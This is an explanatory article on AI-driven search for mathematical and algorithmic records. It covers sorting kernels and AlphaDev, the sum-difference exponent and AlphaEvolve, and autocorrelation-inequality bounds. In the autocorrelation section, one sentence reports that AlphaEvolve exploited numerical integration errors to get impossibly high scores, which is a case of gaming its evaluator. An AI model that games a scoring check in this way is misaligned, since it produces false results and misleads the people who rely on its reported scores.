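Ullrich and Hack leave out loads and stores and start with all the values in registers, plus one spare register. This reduces AlphaDev's 17 instructions for three values to 11, and its 28 for four values to 20. Their programs can use four kinds of instruction: move, compare, move if less and move if greater. They omit AlphaDev's conditional moves that act when the compared values are equal, because the order of equal values doesn't matter.

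With four registers, each instruction has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible forms, so there are 64¹¹, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, programs of 11 instructions. For four values there are 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ programs of 20 instructions, too many for any computer to check one at a time.

The search builds programs one instruction at a time and runs each partial program on every possible order of the values at once. For three values, it keeps six rows, one for each order of 1, 2 and 3, and each row records the contents of the registers. Four values need 24 rows and five need 120. A program is complete when all the rows are sorted. The instructions contain no fixed numbers and can only compare values with each other, so a program that sorts every order of 1, 2 and 3 also sorts any other three different numbers.

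Testing only lists of zeros and ones, the usual shortcut for sorting networks, isn't enough in general to check programs that use conditional moves, although it works for compare-and-swap steps. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program for four values that sorts every list of zeros and ones but fails to sort 4, 3, 2, 1.

A* search is a standard method that explores the most promising partial solutions first. Ullrich and Hack measure promise mainly by the number of different orders left among the rows, which a complete program reduces to one. For example, if the rows contain the orders 1-2-3, 1-3-2, 2-1-3 and 2-3-1, a compare-and-swap on the last two registers reduces these four orders to two, 1-2-3 and 2-1-3.

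This measure only determines what the search tries first. Rules that discard partial programs shrink the search the most. Some of these rules always keep at least one of the shortest programs, but others might discard them all.

| Rule | Always leaves at least one shortest program? |
|---|---|
| Discard a program that has erased one of the values in any row | Yes |
| Discard a program if sorting any single row would take more instructions than remain | Yes |
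| Keep only one of several partial programs that have the same effect on every row | Yes |
| Compare two registers in one order only, since the reverse order gives the same information | Yes |
| Add an instruction only if it begins a shortest program for at least one row | No |
| Discard a program that leaves more than k times as many different orders as the best program one instruction shorter | No |

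For the rule about single rows, the search program first works out how many instructions it would take to sort each row on its own. This is easy because the row's order is known, so a sorting program only has to move the values to their places. Sorting all the rows takes at least as many instructions as sorting the hardest one.

The last rule in the table saves the most time, and k controls how strict it is. With k = 2, the search for three values still found all 5,602 programs of 11 instructions. With k = 1.5 it found 838, and with k = 1 it found 222. For four values, finding a first program took 763 seconds with k = 2 and 2.4 seconds with k = 1. Although k = 2 lost no programs for three values, it isn't guaranteed to do the same for larger problems.

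### Finding a program and proving it shortest

At its fastest settings, the search took 97 milliseconds to find a program that sorts three values, 2.4 seconds for four values and 11 minutes for five. Ullrich and Hack compared these times with AlphaDev's published times because they could not run AlphaDev, whose full code is not public.

| Values | Ullrich and Hack | AlphaDev | Random edits to a known program |
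|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 ms | 6 min | 0.4 s |
| 4 | 2.4 s | 30 min | 0.6 s |
| 5 | 11 min | about 1,050 min | about 345 min |

AlphaDev took between about 95 and 3,700 times as long as Ullrich and Hack's search, although it ran on much more powerful hardware. Mankowitz and colleagues trained it on up to 16 cores of Google's specialised AI chips, with up to 512 further processes playing the game. Much of the difference arose because AlphaDev had to learn which partial programs were promising, while Ullrich and Hack built this knowledge into their rules. AlphaDev also had some rules, such as never making two comparisons in a row, but these limited which instructions it could add next and did not measure how close a partial program was to sorting the values.

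The last column of the table refers to a conventional method that AlphaDev's developers also tried. It makes random changes to a program and tends to keep those that improve it. Starting from nothing, it did not find the shortest programs, but when it started from a correct program close to the best known length, it matched AlphaDev's lengths for three, four and five values. A good starting point also made a large difference to an ordinary search in the case of 5×5 matrices.

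Ullrich and Hack also tried general-purpose tools, including constraint solvers and planning software. Several found a program that sorts three values, one in under a second, but none found a program for four values, even with a week on a machine with a terabyte of memory.

The 2.4-second search for four values used k = 1, so it could not show that 20 instructions was the minimum. To prove that, Ullrich and Hack switched off the rule that uses k and searched for programs of 19 instructions. The search covered every possibility and found none. It took two weeks, about half a million times as long as finding the 20-instruction program.

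The usual network for four values has five steps of four instructions each, or 20 in total. The exhaustive search showed that no shorter program exists under these rules, which explains why AlphaDev only matched the human benchmark. AlphaDev's failure to improve on it had been only weak evidence that 20 was the minimum.

For three values, Ullrich and Hack confirmed that 11 is the minimum, in agreement with AlphaDev's own brute-force check. One of the constraint solvers also found 33,612 shortest programs, including some that differ only in where they leave the sorted values. Without these repetitions it found 5,602, the same number as the A* search. Because the two methods are quite different, their agreement makes an error in either much less likely.

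For five values, the search found programs with 33 instructions but did not prove that this is the minimum. AlphaDev's 42-instruction program contains only 32 instructions apart from its five loads and five stores. It stores the smallest value as soon as it has found it, which frees a register for reuse. Ullrich and Hack's model has no memory to store values in, so it cannot represent this trick, and they did not establish whether 32 instructions are enough without it.

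This also limits what their proof for four values implies about AlphaDev's count of 28. The proof rules out 19 instructions for programs that keep all their values in registers. A program that frees a register early might still need only 27 instructions in total, although the proof makes this less likely. This doubt doesn't apply to three values if AlphaDev's brute-force check was correct, because that check covered whole programs of fewer than 17 instructions, including loads and stores.

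### The fastest of 5,602 programs

After finding every shortest program for sorting three values, Ullrich and Hack timed them all. They put the loads and stores back, so each program again had 17 instructions, and ran it on random values between −10,000 and 10,000. They timed AlphaDev's program, those of Neri and mimicry, and several ordinary C++ and Rust programs in the same way. They then used each program inside quicksort and mergesort, two standard methods for sorting long lists.

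| Program for three values | Alone | Rank | In quicksort | Rank | In mergesort | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest from the exhaustive search | 5.8 ms | 1 | 759 ms | 1 | 1,223 ms | 2 |
| Plain program with ordinary swaps | 6.6 ms | 928 | 778 ms | 633 | 1,318 ms | 3,667 |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 ms | 1,494 | 787 ms | 1,129 | 1,297 ms | 2,113 |
| Neri | 7.1 ms | 4,483 | 776 ms | 546 | 1,220 ms | 1 |
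| mimicry | 8.0 ms | 5,569 | 782 ms | 845 | 1,327 ms | 4,202 |
| Slowest from the exhaustive search | 10.9 ms | 5,614 | 982 ms | 5,623 | 1,595 ms | 5,623 |

AlphaDev's program is as short as possible, but it ranked 1,494th for speed when the programs ran alone. It took about 16% longer than the fastest program of the same length, while the slowest took 88% longer than the fastest. Minimum length is therefore a poor guide to speed, and an exhaustive search for the shortest program could have returned the slowest one in the table.

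The ranks make the differences in speed look larger than they are. Thousands of programs have very similar times, so a difference of 0.1 milliseconds separates rank 928 from rank 1,494. In quicksort, AlphaDev's program took less than 4% longer than the fastest one. Choosing the fastest of 5,602 measurements also favours programs that had a lucky run, and the published times have no error margins. The fastest program's lead over AlphaDev's may therefore be somewhat smaller than measured.

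The order of the three-value programs also changed from test to test, so no single measurement shows which is fastest in general. Ullrich and Hack entered whichever of Neri's programs did best in each test. One ranked 4,483rd when run alone, and a different one ranked first in mergesort, though Ullrich and Hack considered its lead over their own program insignificant. Neri's 18-instruction program was faster than AlphaDev's in his own tests, but slower when Ullrich and Hack ran it alone with a different compiler and processor.

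In just over a week, the search with k = 1 produced more than 2.2 million 20-instruction programs for four values, too many to time. Ullrich and Hack scored each by its estimated speed and timed 4,000 of the most promising. The fastest took 9.4 milliseconds, compared with 10.4 for AlphaDev's and 8.8 for mimicry's vector program. These times support mimicry's claim that its four-value program is faster than AlphaDev's, though the margin is much smaller than in mimicry's own tests. For five values, the fastest program in a sample took 14.8 milliseconds and AlphaDev's took 16.2.

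### Length as a measure of speed

Mankowitz and colleagues, who developed AlphaDev, call a program's length "only a proxy" for its performance, but they used it to score programs that sort a fixed number of values because it is quick to count. Before relying on it, they generated programs of different lengths and timed each one. The correlation between length and running time was 0.98 to 1.00 for three to seven values, where 1 means an exact straight-line relationship.

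These correlations come from programs of different lengths. In the test for three values, the programs had about 18 to 22 instructions, and longer ones were reliably slower. The correlation doesn't measure differences between programs of the same length, which Ullrich and Hack found took from 5.8 to 10.9 milliseconds. Length is therefore a good way to reject a program with several useless instructions, but it can't help a search choose among programs that are already at the minimum length.

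Programs of the same length can run at different speeds because a modern processor works on several instructions at once. An instruction that depends on the result of an earlier one has to wait for it, so the longest chain of such instructions strongly affects the running time. Some instructions also take more work than others. Ullrich and Hack took both factors into account when they scored the four-value programs, counting 1 for a move, 2 for a compare and 4 for a conditional move.

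The instruction that AlphaDev removed was a move between registers, one of the least demanding kinds for a processor. Many processors just relabel the registers instead of copying anything. The instruction still takes up memory, and the processor still has to read it. Removing it can therefore help, but usually saves less than an eighteenth of the running time.

Shorter programs are not reliably faster when they contain branches. AlphaDev also produced branching programs that sort any number of values up to three, four or five. For these, Mankowitz and colleagues found correlations between length and running time of 0.65, −0.02 and −0.68, so in the largest case longer programs tended to be faster. They scored AlphaDev on measured speed instead of length for these programs. For a programming competition task, this approach led to a 29-instruction program that ran about 12% faster than a human-written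 one with 13 instructions, because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

Changing the permitted instructions can matter more than finding the best program for the original set. Processors have vector instructions that return the smaller or larger of two values, and with these a compare-and-swap takes three instructions instead of four. Ullrich and Hack also searched for kernels that use these instructions and found programs of 8, 15 and 26 instructions for three, four and five values, excluding loads and stores. They proved that 8 and 15 are the minimum.

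| Values | Best conditional-move kernel | Ordinary network with min and max | Best min/max kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.80 ms | 5.29 ms | 4.57 ms |
| 4 | 9.48 ms | 8.12 ms | 7.00 ms |
| 5 | 14.84 ms | 12.23 ms | 10.66 ms |

The ordinary network, which needs no search, was faster with these instructions than the best kernel Ullrich and Hack had found with conditional moves. This was true even for three values, where they had timed every shortest conditional-move program.

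### What the C++ library gained

When DeepMind announced AlphaDev, it reported that libc++ had become up to 70% faster at sorting short lists and about 1.7% faster at sorting lists of more than 250,000 values. The 70% is a reduction in running time. On one Intel processor, for example, the time to sort five integers fell from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds.

These gains are measured against the library's previous code, not against the human benchmarks of 18, 28 and 46 instructions. The four-value program is no shorter than the human benchmark, but the library sorted four values in 57% to 75% less time with it. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the improvements to both branchless code and the swap move. AlphaDev saved no instructions for four values, so nearly all of that gain must come from removing the branches, which an ordinary sorting network also does.

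For long lists, the effect on sorting time depended on the processor and the type of number. In tests by Mankowitz and colleagues with 262,144 values, sorting took between 2.8% less time and 1.2% more. The increase was for numbers with a fractional part on an Intel processor.

Justine found that kernels based on DeepMind's library code gave no benefit in a small sorting routine written in C. The routine sorted 255 megabytes a second with kernels for two to five values, and 275 when a simple method called insertion sort handled the short pieces instead. The test covered one routine on one computer, and it did not use AlphaDev's exact instructions because the compiler translated the kernels from C.

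## AlphaEvolve's bound on sums and differences of sets

Most of AlphaEvolve's matrix schemes stood for at least five months, but its bound on sums and differences of sets, which Google DeepMind announced on the same day, 14 May 2025, stood for only eight days. AlphaEvolve had used a set of 54,265 integers to improve a bound from 2007. On 22 May, Gerbicz (2025) improved the bound again in *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)*, using a set of more than 10⁴³⁵⁴⁶ integers, far too many for any computer to list. On 2 June, Zheng (2025) raised it slightly further in *Sums and differences of sets*.

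The *sumset* A + B of two sets contains every number a + b with a from A and b from B, and the *difference set* A − B contains every number a − b. Adding {0, 1, 3} to itself gives six sums: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Subtracting it from itself gives seven differences, the integers from −3 to 3. A set usually has more differences than sums because swapping two different numbers changes their difference but not their sum.

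The problem is to find how large A − B can be if A + B is at most a fixed multiple of the size of A. Mathematicians express the answer as an exponent, θ. Write |A| for the number of elements in A, and fix a number K greater than 1. An exponent θ is possible if there are arbitrarily large sets A, each with a partner B, for which

|A + B| ≤ K|A| and |A − B| ≥ c|A + B|^θ,

where c is a positive constant that depends only on K. The optimum is the largest possible θ. Leaving c aside, a sumset of a million elements would go with about 7.4 million differences at the 2007 exponent of 1.14465, 8.9 million at AlphaEvolve's 1.1584, and 10.9 million at Zheng's 1.173077.

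### From one finite set to arbitrarily large ones

All these exponents come from a lemma that Gyarmati, Hennecart and Ruzsa (2007) proved in *Sums and differences of finite sets*. Any finite set U of non-negative integers that contains 0 gives the bound

θ ≥ 1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2·max(U) + 1).

For U = {0, 1, 3}, there are 6 sums and 7 differences, and 2·max(U) + 1 is also 7. The bound is 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079. (Strictly, the lemma requires fewer than 2·max(U) + 1 differences, and this set has exactly that many, but Ruzsa had already proved the exponent for it in an earlier paper.)

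The set B consists of all k-digit numbers in base q = 2·max(U) + 1 whose digits come from U. For U = {0, 1, 3} and k = 2, the base is 7 and B is {0, 1, 3, 7, 8, 10, 21, 22, 24}. Two digits from U add up to at most 6, so nothing carries over, and each digit of a sum can take 6 values independently of the other. This gives 6 × 6 = 36 sums and, by a similar argument, 7 × 7 = 49 differences. In general, if U has s sums and d differences, B has sᵏ sums and dᵏ differences, so the ratio between them grows with every digit.

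B can't serve as both sets, because B + B is far larger than B. A therefore combines a long run of consecutive integers, of length proportional to qᵏ, with about (q/s)ᵏ widely spaced copies of B. Adding B to the run lengthens it by at most qᵏ/2, and adding B to the copies gives about (q/s)ᵏ × sᵏ = qᵏ sums. Both amounts are comparable to the length of the run, so A + B is only a constant factor larger than A. Subtracting B from the copies, however, gives about (q/s)ᵏ × dᵏ = qᵏ × (d/s)ᵏ differences. Writing this as a power of qᵏ gives the exponent in the lemma.

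A good set U thus has many more differences than sums but contains no very large numbers. These goals conflict, because the easiest way to keep the differences distinct is to spread the numbers out.

### The 2007 recipe

Gyarmati and her colleagues found by exhaustive search that {0, 1, 3, 6, 13, 17, 21} gives the highest bound of any set with up to 11 elements. The set has 26 sums and 39 differences, and the bound is about 1.1078. For larger sets, they used a construction instead of a search.

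The recipe starts with all lists of m non-negative whole numbers that add up to at most L. It turns each list into one integer by multiplying the entries by fixed weights and adding the results. For m = 2 and L = 1, the lists are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the weights 1 and 3 turn them into 0, 1 and 3. For m = 8 and L = 9, the recipe gives 24,310 integers with about 1.56 million sums and 23.3 million differences, which raises the bound to 1.1165.

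The weights must be far enough apart that different sums of lists do not become the same integer, but large weights increase q. A short program that chose each weight as small as possible raised the bound to 1.1356. For the final version, with m = 11 and L = 7, Gyarmati and colleagues made the weights so small that some sums and differences did coincide. The set lost about 0.6% of its differences and even fewer of its sums, but the benefit of smaller weights outweighed this loss and the bound rose to 1.14465. It stayed there for 18 years.

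### AlphaEvolve's two sets

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to maximise the lemma's bound directly. Each search program it evolved had a fixed time to improve on the best set found so far. The programs did not have to follow the 2007 recipe or any other pattern.

The experiment first produced a set of 2,003 integers that gives a bound of 1.1479. A longer run then produced a related set of 54,265 integers that gives 1.1584. Google DeepMind's May announcement used the larger set, and Gerbicz and Zheng set out to beat its bound.

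An online list of bounds, *The Gyamarti-Hennecart-Ruzsa sum-difference constant*, gives only 1.1479 for AlphaEvolve, although it cites the paper that reports both sets. Anyone relying on that list would think AlphaEvolve raised the bound by about 0.003, when it raised it by about 0.014. Gerbicz's improvement over AlphaEvolve would also look 1.7 times as large as it was.

### Counting a set too large to list

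Gerbicz's only change to the 2007 construction was to leave out every list with an entry above a small cap, h. In a list of m numbers with a total of at most L, the average entry is at most L/m, but a single entry can be as large as L. To allow for that, each of the standard weights is about 2L times the one before. With the cap, the entries can be the digits of a number in base 2h + 1, whatever the value of L, which makes the weights much smaller.

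Counting the elements doesn't require listing them. Take four entries, a total of at most 8 and a cap of 3. Without the cap, the number of lists is the binomial coefficient "12 choose 4", or 495. To count the lists that break the cap, choose one of the four positions and take 4 away from its entry. This leaves a list with a total of at most 4, and there are 70 of those, which makes 4 × 70 = 280 lists to subtract. But a list with two entries of 4, such as (4, 4, 0, 0), has then been subtracted twice. There are six such lists, and adding them back gives

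495 − 280 + 6 = 221.

This method, called inclusion–exclusion, also counts the sums. Adding two of these lists gives a list with entries up to 6 and a total of up to 16, and every such list arises in this way, so there are 2,075 sums.

In each difference, the positive entries add up to at most 8, and so do the absolute values of the negative entries. For each possible number of positive entries, the program counts the ways to choose their positions, the ways to fill them and the ways to fill the rest, and multiplies the three counts. The products add up to 2,307 differences. The largest integer in this set is 1,190, so the bound is only about 1.014. Beating the record requires much larger values of m and L, but the formulas are the same.

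Gerbicz began with L = 64, up to 128 entries and caps from 1 to 7. In less than a second on one processor core, the program found a bound of 1.162997, already higher than AlphaEvolve's. The new bound came from 80 entries and a cap of 5, and the set has more than 10⁴¹ elements.

In these small searches, the best cap was usually 5 and the best number of entries was about 5/4 of L. A full search would have been slow for L = 65,536, so Gerbicz used this pattern to choose which values to try and settled on 81,411 entries. The inclusion–exclusion formula alternately adds and subtracts very large numbers that nearly cancel, so rounding them could make the result wrong. Gerbicz therefore confirmed the final bound with exact whole-number arithmetic, which took about 15 hours.

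The resulting set has about 10⁶¹²²⁹ sums and 10⁷⁵⁹⁰⁰ differences, and q is about 10⁸⁴⁷⁸¹. The logarithms in the lemma are then just these powers of ten, so the bound is

1 + (75,900 − 61,229)/84,781 ≈ 1.17305.

With a cap of 5, each weight is 11 times the one before, rather than about 131,000 times, as it would have been with the standard 2007 weights.

### Letting the set grow without limit

Gerbicz expected that larger values of L would add less than 0.0001. Zheng worked out what happens in the limit as the number of entries and the permitted total grow in proportion while the cap stays fixed.

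The calculation treats each entry as the roll of a fair die with faces numbered from 0 to h. All (h + 1)ᵐ sequences of m rolls are equally likely, so the number of lists in the set is (h + 1)ᵐ times the probability that the total stays within the permitted limit. For a cap of 5, the average roll is 2.5, but the lists in Gerbicz's set average at most about 0.8 per entry. Such a low total is extremely unlikely, and its probability shrinks exponentially as m grows. A standard result called Cramér's theorem gives the rate, I, so the logarithm of the number of lists is close to

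m × (log(h + 1) − I).

The logarithms of the number of sums and of q are also proportional to m in the limit. For the differences, Zheng kept only the term for one number of positive entries. Dropping the other terms can only lower the count, so the bound remains valid. Since every logarithm in the lemma is now proportional to m, m cancels out of the fraction, leaving a function of the cap, the permitted average entry and the share of entries that are positive.

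Zheng maximised this function numerically for caps from 3 to 10. The bound is highest, at about 1.173077, for a cap of 5, and falls steadily on either side, to 1.172138 for a cap of 4 and 1.172856 for 6. The gain over Gerbicz's set is 0.000027, well within what Gerbicz had predicted. This family of sets seems to offer very little further gain, however large the sets become.

| Date | Bound on θ | Found by | Elements in U | Share of the distance from the 2007 bound to 1.25 |
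|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1.14465 | Gyarmati and colleagues | About 30,000 | – |
| By May 2025 | 1.1479 | AlphaEvolve, shorter run | 2,003 | 3% |
| 14 May 2025 | 1.1584 | AlphaEvolve, longer run | 54,265 | 13% |
| 22 May 2025 | 1.173050 | Gerbicz | More than 10⁴³⁵⁴⁶ | 27% |
| 2 June 2025 | 1.173077 | Zheng | Grows without limit | 27% |

### Why the structured sets went further

Terence Tao, a mathematician who took part in the AlphaEvolve experiments, compared the methods in a post about Gerbicz's paper. The 2007 set followed a specific recipe, AlphaEvolve searched without constraints, and Gerbicz returned to a modified recipe with much larger parameters. Tao warned against treating this as a contest. In his view, the strength of a tool like AlphaEvolve is that it can scan many problems for weak published bounds, which human experts can then concentrate on.

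The difference in size explains much of the result. A program that stores a set as a list has to add and subtract the set's elements to score it, and 54,265 integers already form about 1.5 billion pairs. Gerbicz's formulas take only three numbers and apply to sets of any size. The search that took less than a second succeeded because a person had already chosen the shape of the set and worked out how to count it.

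AlphaEvolve did not find this shape by itself in a closely related problem, which asks for the smallest exponent c such that |A − A| ≤ |A + A|^c for every finite set A of integers. The best known example uses the same lists as the 2007 recipe, all lists of m numbers with a total of at most m/2, and gives an exponent of about 1.2715 as m grows. Without hints, AlphaEvolve reached only about 1.21 in a few hours. Georgiev and colleagues also report that expert advice in the prompt almost always improved its results significantly, so it might have done better here if they had suggested the recipe.

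### Two limits, 1.25 and 4/3

Gyarmati and her colleagues proved that no θ above 4/3 is possible. Their proof first shows that

|A − B| ≤ |A + B| × |3B|^(1/3),

where 3B is the set of all sums of three elements of B. An older theorem, Plünnecke's inequality, limits the size of 3B to |A + B|³/|A|². Substituting this gives |A − B| ≤ |A + B|²/|A|^(2/3). Since A has at least |A + B|/K elements, the right-hand side is at most K^(2/3) × |A + B|^(4/3).

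The maximum for bounds obtained from the lemma is lower, at 1.25. For a single set U, the number of differences d is at most s^(4/3), so d/s is at most d^(1/4). All the differences lie between −max(U) and max(U), so d is at most q. Therefore d/s is at most q^(1/4), which limits the lemma's bound to 1 + 1/4.

AlphaEvolve covered about 13% of the distance from the 2007 bound to 1.25, and Gerbicz and Zheng raised this to about 27%. For the distance to 4/3, the figures are 7% and 15%. The best bound is still about 0.077 below 1.25, the limit for the lemma, and 0.160 below 4/3, the limit for the problem itself. Raising the lower bound all the way to 4/3 would take a construction that does not rely on the lemma.

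A set can reach 1.25 only if d equals s^(4/3) and nearly every possible difference occurs. Gerbicz's set meets neither condition, since its d is about s^1.24 and about q^0.895. The first condition may be impossible to meet, because no one has found sets with an exponent above about 1.2715 in the related problem, where 4/3 is also the proven limit. If 1.2715 is the true maximum there, the same argument lowers the lemma's limit from 1.25 to about 1.214, and Zheng's bound has covered about 41% of the distance instead of 27%.

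### Later results on similar problems

In April 2026, the online list still gave 1.173077 as the best lower bound and 4/3 as the best upper bound. Two later papers have similar titles but concern other constants.

The Katz–Tao sum–difference problem asks how many different values x − y can take over a collection of pairs (x, y) when x, y and x + y each take few values. AlphaEvolve's search had improved the record for the problem's exponent only in the eighth decimal place. Farnamfar (2026), in *A New Record for the Katz–Tao Sum–Difference Exponent*, lowered the proven upper limit on that exponent from about 1.8273 to 1.8263. Farnamfar's AI agents searched for proofs of a smaller upper limit rather than for better examples, and independent programs checked the proofs exactly.

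Lin and Li (2026), in *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets*, studied how far the sums of a set can outnumber its differences, the reverse of the usual pattern. A classical inequality shows that |A + A|/|A| is always at most the square of |A − A|/|A|, and they asked whether a power smaller than 2 would also work.

AlphaEvolve found a set showing that the power must be at least 1.1219. Georgiev and colleagues presented this as an improvement on 1.0598, but it was never a record, because Penman and Wells had published sets in 2013 that give 1.1259. Later AI searches raised the bound to 1.1449, and an AI research agent called Hyra raised it to about 1.21. In July 2026, Lin and Li proved that the power is 2.

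Their proof again uses sets too large to list. It starts from the digits 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9. Sums of two digits leave every possible remainder on division by 12, but differences never leave a remainder of 6. For two-digit base-12 numbers made from these digits, the sums leave all 144 possible remainders on division by 144, while the differences leave only 127. As the number of digits grows, the sums still cover every remainder, but the share covered by the differences shrinks towards zero. Lin and Li combine these numbers with a second construction to produce a set for each even number K. These sets show that the power must exceed 2K/(K + 3). For K = 10 this is about 1.54, and the set has more than 10²⁸⁵ elements.

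Hyra helped find this construction only after Lin and Li changed what it could propose. The earlier search scored sets written out in full, so memory and computing time limited their size. Lin and Li let the agents describe constructions and arguments in ordinary language, had another AI model judge which ones to pursue, and obtained the main idea in about 24 hours. They then checked the proof themselves and published a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

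## Step-function bounds where people and AI systems overtook each other

Three other bounds that AlphaEvolve improved in May 2025 rest on lists of numbers short enough to store in a file, unlike the sets that beat its sum-difference bound, which are far too large for a computer to list. The record for one of the three, the bound for the second autocorrelation inequality, has changed hands several times. Higher is better for this bound, and the proven limit is 1. AlphaEvolve raised the published record from 0.88922 to 0.8962. People using conventional optimisation then raised it to 0.9016 and 0.9414, and AlphaEvolve regained the record in November 2025 with 0.961. By June 2026 other AI agents had reached 0.9626.

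### How a list of heights proves a bound

The graph of a *step function* is a row of flat steps, so a list of heights describes the whole function. The *convolution* of a function f with itself is

(f ∗ f)(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx.

Computing f ∗ f for a step function takes only school algebra. Suppose f has two steps of width 1, with heights 2 and 1. Squaring the polynomial 2 + x gives 4 + 4x + x², and the coefficients 4, 4 and 1 are the values of f ∗ f at three successive whole numbers. The graph of f ∗ f starts at 0, runs in straight lines through these values and returns to 0.

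The second autocorrelation inequality concerns how closely such a graph can resemble a box with a flat top and vertical sides. If a function F is never negative, F² is nowhere larger than F times the maximum of F. Therefore

score = ∫F² / (max F × ∫F) ≤ 1,

and only a box scores exactly 1. The problem is to find the smallest number c that no score exceeds when F = f ∗ f and f is never negative.

In the example, the maximum is 4 and the area under F is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. Between neighbouring points with values p and q, the area under F² is (p² + pq + q²)/3, so the four pieces of the graph contribute 5⅓, 16, 7 and ⅓. These add up to 28⅔, so the score is 28⅔/(4 × 9), or about 0.796. This proves that c is at least 0.796.

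A single step gives a triangle, which scores ⅔. Three steps with heights 8, 4 and 3 score 0.829, because the first three coefficients of (8 + 4x + 3x²)² = 64 + 64x + 64x² + 24x³ + 9x⁴ are equal, which gives a flat top instead of a peak. An extra step of height 0 leaves the score unchanged, so allowing more steps never lowers the best score, and finer steps allow shapes that coarse ones can't form.

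If each new height extends the flat top in the same way, the steps approach a curve proportional to 1/√x, with a score of about 0.8825. Greg Martin and Kevin O'Bryant conjectured that no function could do better. *Improved bounds on the supremum of autoconvolutions* (Matolcsi and Vinuesa, 2009) gave a 20-step counterexample that scores 0.88922.

Step functions with a fixed number of equal steps also prevent a search from exploiting numerical integration errors, because the scoring program can compute their scores exactly. In an early experiment on a related problem, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function. It always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited such errors to get impossibly high scores.

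### From 0.889 to 0.961

Boyer and Li (2025) published their function in *An improved example for an autoconvolution inequality* in June 2025, a month after AlphaEvolve's was published. They had found it in November 2024 as part of an undergraduate research project, before they knew of AlphaEvolve's work. AlphaEvolve's 0.8962 was a record among published results, but Boyer and Li had already found a better function.

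Boyer and Li started with 23 steps and used simulated annealing. Their program made random changes to the best list of heights so far, kept the best of each batch, and gradually made the changes smaller. It then split each step into five and switched to gradient ascent, which moves all the heights slightly in the direction that raises the score fastest. A second round of both methods took the list from 115 steps to 575. They then rounded the heights to whole numbers, so the score is an exact fraction that anyone can check without rounding errors.

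Jaech and Joseph (2025), in *Further Improvements to the Lower Bound for an Autoconvolution Inequality*, worked at full resolution from the start. Their program improved many random lists of 768 heights in parallel with Adam, a gradient method that adapts the size of its moves separately for each height. It added random noise early on and regularly replaced the weaker lists with new random ones. The search took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor. After they trimmed zeros from both ends, the best list had 559 steps and scored 0.926529. They then interpolated it to 2,399 steps and ran gradient ascent again, which gave 0.94136. (Their abstract attaches the lower score to the longer list by mistake.)

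Boyer and Li's result prompted Georgiev and colleagues to run AlphaEvolve for longer. Within a few hours its programs were also using gradient methods, and several hours later, with further heuristics, they reached 0.961 with a step function of 50,000 steps. In 2022, by contrast, people had built on an AI system's result, when Kauers and Moosbauer started from AlphaTensor's 5×5 scheme and found a better one.

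| Published | Bound | Steps | Found by | Share of the distance from 0.88922 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.88922 | 20 | Matolcsi and Vinuesa | – |
| May 2025 | 0.8962 | 50 | AlphaEvolve | 6% |
| June 2025 | 0.901564 | 575 | Boyer and Li | 11% |
| By September 2025 | 0.926529 | 559 | Jaech and Joseph | 34% |
| By September 2025 | 0.94136 | 2,399 | Jaech and Joseph | 47% |
| November 2025 | 0.961 | 50,000 | AlphaEvolve | 65% |

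### Finer steps or better search

AlphaEvolve's second function has a thousand times as many steps as its first, so the rise from 0.8962 to 0.961 does not measure how much its search improved. Jaech and Joseph also ran their method with only 50 steps and got 0.90331, which helps to separate the effect of more steps from the effect of a better search.

| Comparison | Steps | Gain | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
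| AlphaEvolve's first function to Jaech and Joseph's shortest | 50 to 50 | 0.007 | Search |
| Boyer and Li to Jaech and Joseph | 575 to 559 | 0.025 | Search |
| Jaech and Joseph, same method | 50 to 559 | 0.023 | Steps |
| Jaech and Joseph, after interpolation | 559 to 2,399 | 0.015 | Steps, with more gradient ascent |
| Jaech and Joseph to AlphaEvolve's second function | 2,399 to 50,000 | 0.020 | Both |

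At 50 steps, the better search improved on AlphaEvolve's result by as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the 2009 record. Extra steps make a better score possible but don't guarantee that a search will find it. The new 50-step function scored slightly better than Boyer and Li's, which has more than eleven times as many steps.

Jaech and Joseph suggest that Boyer and Li's program settled on a shape while the steps were coarse and kept that shape when it split the steps. Their own best functions have a tall block at one end, then a long stretch of zeros, and then a comb of narrow teeth. A list of 23 heights is too short to represent such a comb. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the two searches differ in other ways, including the gradient method and the number of random starts.

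### AI agents in 2026

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduced TTT-Discover. Its main difference from AlphaEvolve is that it keeps training its language model on the single problem it is trying to solve, while AlphaEvolve's model stays the same throughout a search and only its prompts change. The training rewards the best attempts rather than a good average. A run makes 50 rounds of 512 attempts with an openly available model and costs about $500.

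On the second inequality, TTT-Discover reached 0.9591, just short of AlphaEvolve. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give 0.9015 as the best human result, overlooking Jaech and Joseph's 0.94136. The omission makes AlphaEvolve's lead over people look three times as large as it was.

Together AI's *EinsteinArena-new-SOTA*, a collection of results by AI agents, includes a step function from March 2026 that scores 0.961206, slightly above the 0.961021 from AlphaEvolve's published list. According to the collection, a system called ImprovEvolve had reported 0.96258 without releasing the step heights. Nobody outside can rerun the calculation without them, so this claim doesn't have the same standing as the other bounds.

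In June, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) reported a bound of 0.9626 from EinsteinArena, where AI agents submit solutions and build on one another's. In successive submissions, the agents either divided the function into more steps or refined the heights locally, much as Boyer and Li's program had done on its own.

### The first autocorrelation inequality

The first inequality asks how low the peak of f ∗ f can be. Here f is never negative, it is zero outside an interval of length ½, and the area under it is 1. The question comes from the study of Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. For n equal steps, *EvoDuet* (2026) gives the score as

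2n × (largest coefficient of the squared polynomial) / (sum of the heights)².

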